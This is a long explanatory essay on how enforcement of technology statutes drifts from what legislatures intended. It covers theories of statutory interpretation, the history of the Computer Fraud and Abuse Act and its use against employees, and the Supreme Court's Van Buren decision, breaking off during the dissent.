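# How enforcement of technology laws drifts from legislative intent, and what that predicts for AI laws

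## What does it mean for enforcement to drift from legislative intent?

A legislature usually passes a law to address a particular wrong. Prosecutors, regulators, businesses that sue and ultimately judges then decide how to apply it. After some years, the cases may have little to do with that wrong. The US Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in the 1980s to target people who break into computers, but employers later used it against departing staff. A 1998 ban on breaking the digital locks that protect copyrighted works came to be used in a dispute over printer cartridges.

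Drift is a lasting gap between the conduct a legislature meant a law to reach and the conduct people actually use it against. When people use the law against conduct the legislature did not have in mind, the drift is usually called scope creep. When enforcers rarely pursue conduct the law plainly covers, it is under-enforcement. A single unusual prosecution does not count as drift. The subject has become practical again because American states and the European Union passed a wave of AI laws between 2023 and 2026, and those laws have no long record of use.

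### Who can enforce a statute

Government prosecutors bring criminal charges, which can lead to prison. The Department of Justice brings them under federal law, and state and local prosecutors bring them under state law. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, which usually includes proving a guilty state of mind. When a federal statute doesn't specify a mental state, courts generally require proof that the defendant acted at least knowingly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025).

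Civil enforcement also goes through the courts, but a losing defendant faces a payment or an injunction (an order to do something or to stop), and the party suing normally has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer and in most states an elected official, can sue under many state laws. Federal agencies can sue under statutes that Congress assigns to them. Private parties generally need a private right of action, a provision that lets them sue under the statute. One such provision allows victims of international terrorism to sue those who aided it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs used it against social media companies, arguing that the Islamic State had benefited from their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim.

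In administrative enforcement, an agency writes rules, investigates and issues orders or fines, and a court reviews the result afterwards. An agency can widen even a criminal law this way. The federal firearms bureau decided by rule that bump stocks, attachments that let a semiautomatic rifle fire almost like an automatic one, were "machineguns", which it is generally a crime to possess. Michael Cargill handed in two bump stocks and sued, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held that the bureau had exceeded its authority.

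Many statutes allow enforcement by several of these routes, and the combination affects drift. A prosecutor can decline a case because they think Congress had worse conduct in mind, but a private plaintiff who could win damages has little reason to hold back.

### Where lawyers look for intent, and why they disagree

The search for legislative intent starts with the text, including any findings or statement of purpose enacted with it. The next source is legislative history, the record of a bill's passage, some parts of which carry more weight than others. *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023) reports a study that interviewed 30 congressional staff members and ranked these materials by reliability. Committee reports ranked highest, followed by statements by a committee's chair or senior minority member on matters within its remit, other remarks at hearings and drafting sessions, and finally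 all other floor speeches. The Supreme Court has likewise written that floor debates "reflect at best the understanding of individual Congressmen."

Many judges distrust all legislative history. According to the law professor Lawrence Solan, they object that nobody enacted the committee reports, that the record is often contradictory and sometimes planted to sway future judges, and that it does not represent every member's views. One judge compared using legislative history to "looking over a crowd and picking out your friends."

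This reflects a dispute between two schools of statutory interpretation. Purposivists ask what problem the legislature was trying to solve and interpret unclear words to solve it. Textualists ask what a reasonable reader would take the words to mean. They argue that only the words made it through the bargaining and the vote, so a judge who enforces an unstated purpose may be undoing a compromise.

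In a 1992 article, "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'", the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle used the theory of voting to challenge the idea that a legislature has an intent. Suppose a state legislature is deciding what to do about men who fly drones over their neighbours' gardens to film sunbathers. It has three equal blocs. The first prefers a ban, then a licensing scheme, then no law. The second prefers licensing, then no law, then a ban. The third prefers no law, then a ban, then licensing. Two of the three blocs prefer a ban to licensing, two prefer licensing to no law, and two prefer no law to a ban, so the outcome depends on the order of the votes. If the chairman puts licensing against no law first, and the winner against a ban, the ban passes, although a majority would rather have no law. The legislature as a whole has no consistent preference that could be called its intent.

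Textualists and purposivists have largely accepted this. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, points out that purposivists of the mid-century Legal Process school shared the textualists' doubt that Congress has any subjective intention about the hard questions that reach the courts. Both schools therefore construct an objective intent, but they differ over which materials to use. The legal scholar Victoria Nourse, in *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, dismisses "cheap intent skepticism". She argues that groups do act and decide, and that the meaning of a decision can come from its legislative context, so there is no need to imagine a group mind.

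Studying drift doesn't require settling much of this dispute. Manning's doubt concerns difficult issues, and whether the drone law was a response to peeping is not one of them, whatever each member privately thought of it. A textualist can agree that the law targeted peeping and still hold that its words govern when they reach further. That is a claim about what courts should do with drift, not about whether drift exists. Enforcers also read the legislative record. The federal appeals judge Robert Katzmann (2012) observed that agencies are responsive to Congress's view that such materials are essential to construing statutes.

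### How to measure drift

A practical way to measure drift is to write down the law's stated target, based on the enacted text and the more reliable parts of the legislative record, and compare it with the cases people filed. Suppose the drone law forbids anyone to "record a person on private property by unmanned aircraft without consent", and that ten years produce 40 cases. Six of them, or 15 percent, are against people who filmed their neighbours, the law's stated target. Farm businesses brought 25 against animal-welfare campaigners, and the other nine are against surveyors and estate agents.

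A count like this misses threatening letters and settlements reached before anyone files a case, though these may be the most common uses of a law. If there are no cases, enforcers may have neglected the law or the law may have deterred people. Telling which requires an estimate of how much of the conduct continues. Early cases are unrepresentative because enforcers choose them carefully. The analyst must also define the target before looking at the cases. If the target were as loose as "misuse of drones", all 40 cases would fit it and the count would show no drift.

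### Four things that can happen to a law

People often run together four changes that have different causes. The drone law can illustrate each.

The legislature may amend it. If a later bill replaces "unmanned aircraft" with "any remotely operated device", the law covers wheeled robots as well. It is wider, but this is not drift, because the legislature has moved the target itself. (An amendment can also ratify a use that enforcers had already made of the old words, which a reader of the current text alone will miss.)

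Enforcers and plaintiffs may widen a law's use while its wording stays the same. For example, a pork producer might sue under a law against filming people on private property by drone, because campaigners flew a drone over its barns and filmed workers. The workers are people and the farm is private property, so the wording does not prevent the suit. Scope creep occurs if suits like this become a routine use of the law.

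The law may fall into disuse. For example, a woman reports a drone over her garden, but the police cannot find the pilot. After a few such complaints they stop trying, and the filming continues with nobody bringing cases.

A court may instead narrow the law, so that it survives but covers less than the enforcer claimed. In this kind of judicial narrowing, a judge might hold that to "record a person" means to make that person the subject of the film, and the pork producer would lose. Narrowing often closes a gap that enforcers had opened between enforcement and legislative intent, but it can also open one. If the judge had ruled that a garden visible from the air does not count as private property, the sunbathers would have lost the protection the legislature wrote for them.

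Real statutes go through several of these in turn. In *McNally v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court read the federal mail fraud law to protect only property rights. Congress responded in 1988 by extending the law to schemes to deprive others of "honest services". Prosecutors used the new language, and in *Skilling v. United States* (2010) the Court limited it to bribes and kickbacks. Comparing only the first and last states of the law would show a modest widening but miss the reversals in between.

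*Bond v. United States* (2014) is an unusually clear case of prosecutors using a law beyond its target and a court then narrowing it. After her husband got another woman pregnant, Bond put caustic chemicals on things the other woman was likely to touch. Federal prosecutors charged her under a chemical weapons statute, which covered any chemical capable of causing permanent harm unless the use was peaceful. The definition literally covered what she did, but her conduct was far from the statute's target, which was plain from the record. The Court observed that Congress had designed the statute for chemical warfare, and refused to turn it into "a massive federal anti-poisoning regime".

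Besides ordinary interpretation, judges can use two doctrines to narrow a criminal law. One is the rule of lenity, which resolves real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In 1820 Chief Justice John Marshall refused to extend a statute about killings on the "high seas" to a killing on a river because, as SCOTUSblog recounts, he held that defining crimes was the legislature's job. It is uncertain how much force the rule still has. Johnson (2025) writes in *Major-Questions Lenity* that the Supreme Court broke with the tradition of strict construction nearly a century ago and that commentators have called for its revival ever since. The Court still reaches lenient results, often without naming the rule. In 2024 it held that a federal bribery law did not cover after-the-fact gifts to state and local officials. The majority gave six reasons without calling any of them lenity,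 but Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that lenity was at work. Where one statute carries both criminal and civil liability, the Court has insisted that it mean the same thing for both, so a reading that favours criminal defendants also limits civil suits.

The void-for-vagueness doctrine is harsher, since it can strike a law down. It rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process and asks whether ordinary people can tell what the law forbids and whether the law gives police and prosecutors minimal guidelines. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court has called the guidelines the more important part. They matter for drift because a law without guidelines lets the people who use it choose its target. A ban on remaining "in any one place with no apparent purpose" failed the test. But vagueness challenges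 are hard to win, the standard is looser for civil laws than for criminal ones, and judges must first try to save the statute by reading it narrowly, which is how these challenges often end.

### Why theorists expect drift

The best-known explanation comes from criminal law. In *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, the law professor William Stuntz (2001) argued that criminal codes mostly empower prosecutors, "the criminal justice system's real lawmakers", rather than determine whom the state punishes. Both legislators and prosecutors have reasons to favour broad offences. Legislators who vote for them get credit for toughness and face few of the consequences, since someone else decides whom to charge and takes the blame for bad charges. Prosecutors get offences that are easier to prove, and where offences overlap they can threaten several charges at once to bargain for a guilty plea.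 In a reply to a critic, Stuntz (2002) added that American criminal law is deep as well as broad, so a single incident can yield a dozen or more charges. Neither side expects anyone to enforce such laws fully. On this account, prosecutors make the law in practice by choosing whom to charge, and legislation is a "side-show", a phrase of Stuntz's that McAdams (2012) uses in *The Political Economy of Criminal Law and Procedure*.

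Stuntz's theory explains well why legislators risk so little by writing broad laws, but it is weaker at predicting which way the law will move. *De-Democratizing Criminal Law* (2020), a book review, describes his account as a "one-way ratchet", yet the law has sometimes moved the other way. Congress shortened some mandatory sentences in 2018, and the Supreme Court now narrows federal criminal statutes so regularly that one appellate judge called such rulings "nearly an annual event". Stuntz also wrote mainly about crimes that voters fear, whereas few legislators win elections on copyright.

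Political scientists reached a similar expectation by studying agencies. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of federal rulemaking, uses the term "bureaucratic drift" when an agency with delegated power makes different policy from what lawmakers wanted. It traces the idea to Shepsle and to Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast. In *The Political Economy of Law*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, who also write together as McNollgast, describe their method as sequential game theory, in which players move in turn and each anticipates the next player's move.

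In a simple version of the game, the strictness of drone rules runs from 0 to 10. The lower chamber wants 4 and the upper chamber wants 6. They settle on 5 and leave the details to an agency whose staff would like 9. If the agency writes rules at 7, both chambers would rather have 6 and can pass a bill to get it. If it writes them at 6, the lower chamber objects, but the upper chamber has what it wants and will not vote for a correction. The agency therefore goes to 6 and stays there. By the same logic, an agency whose staff would like 1 goes to 4, so the model predicts under-enforcement as readily as scope creep. The agency's room to drift is the distance between the positions of the players who must agree to correct it.

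Legislatures can limit drift with procedures such as deadlines, public notice and hearings, which warn affected groups early enough to complain. But Shepsle argued that the more firmly lawmakers tie an agency to the legislature, the more they expose their bargain to the lawmakers who later replace them. Although the theory is about agencies, it should apply even more strongly to an elected attorney general or a private plaintiff, because a legislature has fewer ways to control them.

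### Deliberately broad laws

Wide use of a statute does not always depart from what the legislature wanted. Brannon notes that lawmakers often make statutes general on purpose. They may want to cover situations they cannot foresee, or to leave interpretation to the agency that will enforce the law. Vague wording can also result from compromise, and sometimes a statute is silent because nobody thought of the problem. If the drone law's sponsors chose "record a person" because they expected uses of drones worse than peeping, it is harder to call the suits over pig barns drift. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), when it applied the ban on sex discrimination at work to harassment between men. The Court conceded that such harassment was not the main evil that concerned Congress, but said that prohibitions often go beyond the main evil to cover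 comparable ones.

There is a theoretical case for laws that delegate to agencies. Callander and Krehbiel treat delegation as a way for government to adapt to drift, though they use the term for a change in a law's effects when conditions change and its text does not, rather than for a change in enforcement. Political institutions could in principle cancel such drift completely. In their model this rarely happens, because the lawmakers who control the agenda can benefit from the changed conditions at the losing side's expense.

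The argument that broad wording is a deliberate delegation is strong where a statute names an agency, gives it power to make rules and states a general aim. It is weaker where the statute lists specific abuses and then adds a loose phrase at the end, or where private plaintiffs can sue without an agency first interpreting the text. Breadth may also be deliberate on one point but not on another. The definition in the chemical weapons law was broad, evidently because any list of chemicals would go out of date as soon as somebody made a new one. That is a reason to cover every chemical, but not every quarrel in which somebody uses one.

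## How did a law against computer hacking come to be used against employees and competitors?

Between 1984 and 2008, Congress deliberately expanded the CFAA through amendments, from covering a few kinds of sensitive record to covering almost any information on almost any computer. But it never defined "authorization", the word on which most of the act's offences depend, and in 1994 it let private parties sue. Employers then noticed that the wording could fit a salesman who copied the customer list before leaving about as well as it fit a hacker. Only this use by employers counts as drift, but it depended on the broader coverage, the undefined term and the right to sue.

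### The hacker Congress had in mind

The usual account starts with the film *WarGames* (1983), in which a high school student nearly starts a world war by mistaking the computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal for a video game. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023), President Ronald Reagan reportedly watched it at Camp David and then asked his advisers whether the plot was possible. The House committee that reported the 1984 bill also mentioned the film. At the time, newspapers were following the 414s, young hackers who had got into sensitive government and business systems.

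Congress had been interested in computer crime since the 1970s, but the film gave it a picture of the offender. Jonathan Mayer's *Cybercrime Litigation* (2016) gives two examples from the early hearings: a break-in at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and tampering with medical records at the Sloan Kettering cancer center. In 1986, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported that there was little reliable information about the amount and severity of computer crime.

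The House committee described its aim in both broad and narrow terms. The broad description, which a federal court later quoted in *Sandvig v. Sessions*, was "deterring the criminal element from abusing computer technology", which could cover almost any misconduct at a keyboard. The narrow one compared the forbidden conduct to "breaking and entering" and distinguished it from merely using a computer to commit a crime, as a robber uses a gun. This comparison is the better guide to the committee's target, because the committee used it to show what the act would exclude.

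The 1984 act created three offences, which made it a crime to access a computer without authorization and then obtain national security information, obtain financial information, or use, change, destroy or disclose information on a government computer. The first was a felony and the other two were misdemeanours. Prosecutors indicted only one person under it, a 26-year-old data processor, before Congress rewrote the act in 1986.

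Even this narrow act covered people who had permission to use a computer but used it "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend". Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the law put government whistleblowers at risk, and Senator Charles Mathias proposed an amendment to limit how it applied to government employees. So a few members saw from the start that a hacking law could reach employees, at least those in government.

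### What Congress added

The Justice Department complained that the 1984 act made prosecution difficult. Congress responded in 1986 by adding new offences, including accessing a computer to defraud, damaging a computer, and trafficking in passwords. It also replaced the act's wording about the purposes of access with the phrase "exceeds authorized access", which means using permitted access to get or change information that the user is "not entitled so to obtain or alter".

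In 1986 Congress narrowed the offence of obtaining information by raising the required mental state from "knowingly" to "intentionally". David Thaw (2013), in *Criminalizing Hacking, not Dating*, quotes a leading sponsor, Representative William Hughes, explaining that he wanted to protect people who "stumble into" someone else's file. Hughes described the target as the "technologically sophisticated criminal" and said that the bill enlarged federal jurisdiction "in an appropriate but limited manner".

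The 1994 amendments had a greater effect on how the law was later used. The damage offence of 1986 applied only to people with no right to use the machine, and prosecutors had turned down cases against insiders who planted malicious code in systems they had permission to use. Congress extended the offence to insiders. It also let victims sue for compensation or an injunction.

In 1996 Congress widened the offence of obtaining information, which had mainly protected financial and credit records, to cover any information from a federal agency or a "protected computer". That new term included every computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication. Congress was responding to two problems. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1991 that a computer program could not count as stolen goods because it was intangible. And federal auditors had found in 1993 that people with legitimate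 access to the national crime database were selling its records and looking up their friends and relatives. Most of them escaped prosecution because no law dealt specifically with such misuse.

The second problem concerned insiders. The Senate Judiciary Committee's 1996 report described individuals who "abuse their authority to use" a computer. Under the damage offence, Congress now made outsiders liable even for damage they caused by accident, and authorized users only for damage they intended. But the offence of obtaining information applied equally to anyone who lacked authorization or exceeded it.

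The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 extended the definition of a protected computer to machines abroad whose use affects American commerce. It also defined the "loss" a victim may count to include the costs of responding to an incident and assessing the damage. This helped private plaintiffs, who usually have to show a loss of at least $5,000. In 2008 Congress dropped a requirement that the offender obtain information through an interstate communication. It also widened "protected computer" to include any computer "affecting" interstate or foreign commerce, wording that extends a statute to the limit of Congress's constitutional power over commerce.

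*Investigating and Prosecuting 21st Century Cyber Threats* (2013), which Orin Kerr wrote for a House subcommittee, divides the offence as it stood after 2008 into three elements. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or exceeded authorized access, obtained information, and obtained it from a protected computer. Kerr is a law professor who had worked on the act as a federal prosecutor and later defended people against broad readings of it. Reading something on a screen is enough to obtain information, and the information needn't be private or valuable. Kerr thought the definition of a protected computer might plausibly include some toasters and coffeemakers. The last two elements are therefore present almost every time anyone uses a computer, so guilt depends on the first.

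Mayer points out that Congress's largest expansion of the act, in 1996, came nearly a decade before the boom in private suits. The expansions therefore do not explain the timing of the boom.

### Three theories of authorization

The act does not define "without authorization", and its definition of "exceeds authorized access" leaves open what the user was entitled to. Judges interpreted these terms in three ways.

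Under the agency theory, an employee's permission to use the company's computers depends on loyalty to the company. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), an employee who had decided to go into business for himself wiped his work laptop before returning it. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that he had lost his authorization by breaching his duty of loyalty, even though the company had given him the laptop. The theory makes legality depend on the employee's state of mind, so the same use of a computer becomes unlawful once he decides to betray his employer.

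Under the contract theory, the computer owner's written rules set the limits of authorized access. In *United States v. Rodriguez* (2010), a Social Security Administration employee had looked people up in the agency's database for personal reasons, though its policy allowed access only for official business. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held that he had exceeded his authorized access by breaking the policy. The Justice Department argued that the theory also applied to a website's terms of use, as when it prosecuted Lori Drew over a false MySpace profile.

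In *Cybercrime's Scope*, Kerr (2003) urged courts to adopt the code-based theory, which limits "without authorization" to cases where someone gets around a restriction built into the software, such as a password. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, took a similar view in *United States v. Nosal* (2012). David Nosal had left an executive search firm and persuaded former colleagues, who had valid logins, to take information from its confidential database to help him set up a rival. The court held that breaking the firm's rules on the use of information did not violate the act. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that the government's reading would leave ordinary people at the mercy of their local prosecutor, since it could criminalize falsely describing oneself online as "tall, dark and handsome".

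Three simple cases show how far apart the theories are.

| What the person did | Agency theory | Contract theory | Code-based theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the customer list for a rival, using a valid login, at a firm with no written policy | Violation | No violation | No violation |
| Checked football scores at work, against written policy | Possible violation | Violation | No violation |
| Logged in with a colleague's stolen password | Violation | Violation | Violation |

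The "possible violation" troubled the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Virginia, in *WEC Carolina Energy Solutions v. Miller* (2012). The company alleged that a departing employee had downloaded its documents and used them on behalf of a competitor. The court rejected the claim, reasoning that under the agency theory an employee who looked at Facebook against company policy would instantly lose all authority to use the company's computers.

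The contract theory also defeated the safeguard that Hughes had explained in 1986. The word "intentionally" protects someone who wanders into the wrong file by mistake, but it does little for someone who knowingly violates a policy. Kerr gave the subcommittee the example of a political blog that admits only readers who plan to vote Republican. Under the contract theory, a Democrat who reads the rule and then reads the blog has intentionally exceeded authorized access and committed a federal crime.

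By the end of 2012, the Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had accepted one of the broad readings, and the Fourth and Ninth had rejected them. The Second Circuit, in New York, also rejected them in 2015. An employee who misused a work database could therefore be guilty of a federal crime under this act in Florida but not in California. Thaw adds that prosecutors and plaintiffs could often look for a favourable circuit because computer networks cross state lines. The split lasted until the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021.

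Judges on both sides cited the legislative record. In 2000, a federal district court in Washington State relied on Senate reports to read the act broadly in a self-storage company's suit against a competitor that had hired away an employee. Mayer read the record and found only a handful of references to employees taking information, while hacking came up throughout. The concern about insiders was real but limited, and it mostly involved sensitive records held by agencies and banks rather than disputes between competitors.

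### Why employers chose this law

A company whose employee leaves with its files can already sue for breach of contract, breach of the duty of loyalty or theft of trade secrets, but these older claims have limits. A trade secret plaintiff normally has to show that the information was valuable because it was secret and that the company took reasonable steps to protect it. Contract law restricts what an employer can impose, and copyright has an exception for fair use. Mayer notes that computer crime law has no equivalent limits, so a case can depend entirely on whether the employee had permission.

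The act also gave companies a way into federal court, where many prefer to be. Of the civil filings that Mayer read, 51 percent contained no other federal claim. Some of those plaintiffs could have sued in federal court anyway because the parties came from different states, but many could not. Judges noticed, and one said that a company's claim under the act "borders on the frivolous" and was an attempt to create federal jurisdiction artificially.

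Mayer compares this with an earlier statute, the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress passed in 1970 against organized crime and which also allowed private suits. Courts published nine opinions on civil RICO claims in its first decade and more than 200 in the next three years. Lawyers had discovered that they could turn an ordinary commercial dispute into a federal racketeering case and ask for triple damages and legal fees. In 2005 the lawyer Nick Akerman pointed out the resemblance in a legal newspaper and advised colleagues to consider the CFAA whenever a wrong involved a computer. The CFAA offered neither triple damages nor legal fees, so lawyers probably used it because claims were easier to prove and could be heard in federal court.

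Congress allowed civil suits under the CFAA in 1994, but as with RICO, few people brought them for about a decade. Between 2002 and 2012, the number of federal district court opinions in civil CFAA cases rose more than tenfold, with increases in every regional circuit except the District of Columbia. Computer crime was also growing in those years, so the rise alone does not show that plaintiffs had changed what they used the law for, and their allegations have to be examined as well.

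Dyanne Deuel managed medical technicians at the 1-800-GET-THIN chain of surgical clinics. When she sued in 2012, alleging that physicians had covered up malpractice that contributed to a patient's death, her employers sued her under the CFAA for looking at the patient's electronic chart. Another employer responded to a wrongful termination suit by claiming that the worker had violated the act by checking personal email and social media at work, and a court dismissed the claim. Craigslist used the act against a business that republished its classified advertisements, Facebook used it against a site that combined users' feeds from several social networks, and Oracle used it against companies that serviced its software. Pulte Homes, a housebuilder, sued a union under the act for flooding its phone lines with automated calls. The Sixth Circuit held that the calls were not unauthorized access,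 because anyone may telephone a company.

### What the cases of 2012 were about

Anecdotes like these could be exceptions. Several judges had written that most cases under the act still involved "classic" hacking, and critics had replied with stories. To test the judges' claim, Mayer searched Bloomberg Law and Westlaw for federal court documents from 2012 that cited the act, added charging documents that the Justice Department had announced, and read about 600 filings, some 20,000 pages. After he removed irrelevant documents, he had 325 civil pleadings and 106 criminal charging documents covering 133 defendants. He then classified each by the relationship between the parties and by what the defendant had allegedly done.

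| | Civil filings (325) | Criminal defendants (133) |
|---|---|---|
| Employment or commercial dispute | 73% | 57% |
| Defendant a stranger or unidentified | 12% | 33% |
| Taking information | 52% | 62% |
| Getting round a technical barrier | 30% | 51% |

Half of the civil filings named an employee, consultant or contractor as a defendant, and 30 percent named a competitor. Of the filings against a competitor, 78 percent also named a former employee. The typical case was about someone who had left to join or start a rival company. Thirty percent of the filings involved a technical barrier, but few of these were about sophisticated intrusions. More than half concerned stolen passwords, and most of the rest concerned unlocked mobile phones or shared passwords. Six filings overall, or 2 percent, involved malware.

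Half of the filings also alleged breach of contract, 42 percent unfair business practices and 40 percent theft of trade secrets. An employer that lost its CFAA claim would usually have had another claim to rely on. Mayer concluded that the civil provision was redundant and that Congress should repeal it.

Mayer reached a mixed verdict on prosecutions. Employees, consultants or contractors of the victim made up 48 percent of the defendants, and about half of the cases involved no technical barrier. He calls the misuse of data by low-level government employees the most common pattern, though it accounted for only 21 of the 133 defendants. All 21 misused valid credentials for a government system, and 12 of them worked in law enforcement. Auditors had complained about similar misuse in 1993, so it is hard to call these prosecutions a departure from what Congress wanted.

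Other findings reflect better on prosecutors. A third of criminal defendants were strangers to the victim or unidentified, nearly three times the share in civil cases. Three quarters were charged with only one of the act's offences, although the offences overlap and prosecutors could often have added more. Of the defendants who had got past a technical barrier or disabled a system, 58 percent were charged only under the CFAA, which suggests that other federal crimes did not cover the conduct and that the act was serving the purpose Congress intended. Most convicted defendants received no prison sentence.

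Average prison terms were four to five times as long in the 2010s as in the 1990s. Prosecutors also tended to stretch the damage offence, which carries up to ten years, to cover cases that looked more like taking information. Stuntz's theory predicts this behaviour. Mayer concluded that neither the act's critics nor its defenders had described the criminal cases accurately.

The study covers a single year, and the Fourth and Ninth Circuits narrowed the act partway through it. Mayer had to find his cases by keyword, since nobody could search the full text of all federal filings. The Justice Department announcements he added probably favour the more serious prosecutions. He did not remove repeated pleadings from the same civil case, so a long lawsuit with several amended complaints counts more than once. His growth figures, which he presents as estimates, come from a cruder search for opinions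 containing the words "computer fraud and abuse". Mayer also says that he is a critic of the act, and he took part in the litigation over two well-known prosecutions, including that of Aaron Swartz. But he published his data, and his findings on criminal cases do not especially support the critics. The gap between 73 percent and 12 percent is also wide enough that it would remain even if he had misclassified many cases.

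Prosecutions began to climb in the late 1990s, about a decade before civil suits did, and Mayer infers that prosecutors opened the way for private plaintiffs. The timing fits, but legal theories also seem to have passed from civil suits to prosecutions. The self-storage case and *Citrin*, both civil suits, came before the Eleventh Circuit's criminal ruling in *Rodriguez*. Because courts read the statute the same way in civil and criminal cases, an employer that won a broad reading against a former employee also expanded the criminal law, without needing the Justice Department's approval to sue.

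While the act spread into office disputes, it made little difference to serious hackers. Federal prosecutions levelled off in the mid-2000s although computer crime kept growing. Mayer compared the total prison time for computer offences with the money that criminals made, and arrived at very roughly one month in prison for every $100,000. He chose assumptions that made the law look stronger than it was, such as using domestic credit card fraud as a low estimate of the gains. He also found that almost none of the recent large data breaches he examined had led to a lawsuit or a criminal charge.

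The CFAA came to show scope creep and under-enforcement at the same time largely because former employees are usually easier to sue than hackers in other countries. A former employee is easy to identify, lives within reach of an American court and may have money to pay a judgment. Once private parties could sue either one under the CFAA, suits against former employees were bound to outnumber suits against hackers.

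### The case for a broad law

Supporters of broad liability point to the damage computer crime was causing. Criminals were stealing from consumers online, intruders were taking intellectual property from businesses and universities, and foreign governments were taking secrets. Supporters argue that the law normally responds to a growing wrong by imposing liability for it, and that a company should be able to protect its computers and data much as it protects its land. They also argue that prosecutors used strong tools well when they had them, breaking up LulzSec, a group that had breached or disabled more than a dozen online services, and shutting down several large networks of hijacked computers. In 2011 the White House and the Justice Department proposed extending the act further and lengthening its sentences.

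They also have an answer to the example of the football scores. A Justice Department official, David Bitkower, told a Senate subcommittee in 2015 that the department "has no interest in prosecuting such harmless acts", and called the decisions that had narrowed the act "unfortunate". The record partly supports him, since Mayer agrees that prosecutors rarely charged ordinary consumers, journalists or security researchers. But the department's restraint did not bind private plaintiffs, whose 2012 filings were the furthest from hacking.

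Thaw makes a better argument for letting written rules count. Software cannot express everything an owner wants to permit or forbid. A hospital may have to let its nurses open any patient's record in an emergency, so it can only tell them not to read their neighbours' files. If the law recognizes only technical barriers, the owner cannot post an enforceable "no trespassing" sign. Thaw doubts that private lawsuits deter enough, so he would let written limits count but tighten the mental-state requirement. The government would have to prove that the defendant meant to gain unauthorized access, reasonably should have known that the rules forbade it, and acted in order to commit some other unlawful act or one of a list of computer crimes. Under this test, neither the football fan nor the Democrat reading the Republican blog would be guilty.

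Kerr replies that breaking a rule about computer use does not show how much harm someone has done. Prosecutors can charge any fraud or theft committed along the way, and the computer's owner can sue in state court if the rule was part of a contract. If breaking the rule were itself a federal crime, whoever drafts the terms of use would decide what counts as one, and companies draft those terms broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

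That reply works well against the employers in Mayer's data, most of whom had other claims to bring. It is weaker for the misuse of government records, where the victim may have no contract with anyone and where auditors found in 1993 that most culprits went unpunished. A police officer who uses his own valid password to look up records in a database and then sells them has not broken into it, but many people would want the law to cover what he did. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court had to decide whether the CFAA did.

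## What did the Supreme Court's Van Buren decision change?

The Supreme Court first interpreted the CFAA's central terms in June 2021, 35 years after Congress wrote "exceeds authorized access" into the act. In *Van Buren v. United States*, it ruled that people do not violate the act by misusing information they have permission to see. The ruling rejected the theory behind many employers' suits. Prosecutors also can no longer use the act against officials who sell government records they have permission to see, although Congress had such sales in mind when it widened the act in 1996.

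### A paid licence plate search

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a local man for a loan, although his department had warned him to avoid the man. The man recorded the request and reported it. The FBI then set up a sting using a fictitious licence plate. The man offered Van Buren about $5,000 to look up the plate in a law enforcement database, saying he wanted to know whether its owner was an undercover officer. The law professor Paul Ohm writes in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* that this gave the request "a whiff of potential violence".

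Van Buren ran the search with his own valid login. He had been trained on the database and knew that department policy forbade personal use. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction because its 2010 decision in *Rodriguez* had already treated a breach of an employer's computer rules as exceeding authorized access.

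### How the majority read the word "so"

Under the act, people exceed authorized access when they use permitted access to get information they are "not entitled so to obtain". Both sides agreed that Van Buren had permission to use the database, so the case depended on the meaning of "so".

The government took "so" to mean "in that manner or circumstance". Van Buren was entitled to obtain licence plate records for police work but not for a paid favour, so on this reading he was not "entitled so to obtain" them. His lawyers replied that "so" refers to the method the definition has just described, which is using a computer one has permission to use. On their reading, the word covers cases such as a clerk who may request a paper file but has no right to the electronic copy, which her account does not open.

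Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, adopted the second reading. She objected that the government's reading would cover any limit on the circumstances of access, whether set by a statute or a private agreement. In an example from the opinion, repeated in the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a user with permission to open Folder Y does not violate the act by opening it for a forbidden purpose, but a user who gets into Folder X, which is off limits, may.

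Barrett also argued from the act's structure. She read the ban on access "without authorization" as targeting outside hackers, who have no permission at all, and the ban on exceeding authorized access as targeting inside hackers, who enter a part of the system closed to them. Both bans then involve a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter. SCOTUSblog reports that she liked this reading because it treated the two bans consistently. She also pointed out that in 1986 Congress deleted the 1984 act's reference to the purposes of access, which made it odd to read purposes back in. And the act's definitions of "damage" and "loss" concern technical harm such as corrupted files, which has little to do with the misuse of information.

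Barrett wrote that the government's reading would attach criminal penalties to a "breathtaking amount" of commonplace computer activity, from sending a personal email at work to embellishing an online dating profile. Because the text had already led her to reject that reading, she treated these consequences as further support and said the rule of lenity did not apply.

The majority removed much of the act's scope creep without comparing it with what Congress had been trying to stop. A court that started from Congress's aim might have looked for a way to keep officials who sell records within the act while excluding employees who check football scores. The majority was interpreting one definition, which gave it no way to separate the two groups, because both have valid logins and both break a rule about what their access is for.

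### The dissent

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, focused on the word "entitled". He reasoned that being entitled to something means having a right to it, and that such rights usually depend on circumstances. A valet may take a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride. Similarly, under property law, someone with permission to enter land for one purpose trespasses by entering it for another. Thomas concluded that an employee with permission to use a computer for one purpose has no authority to use it for others.

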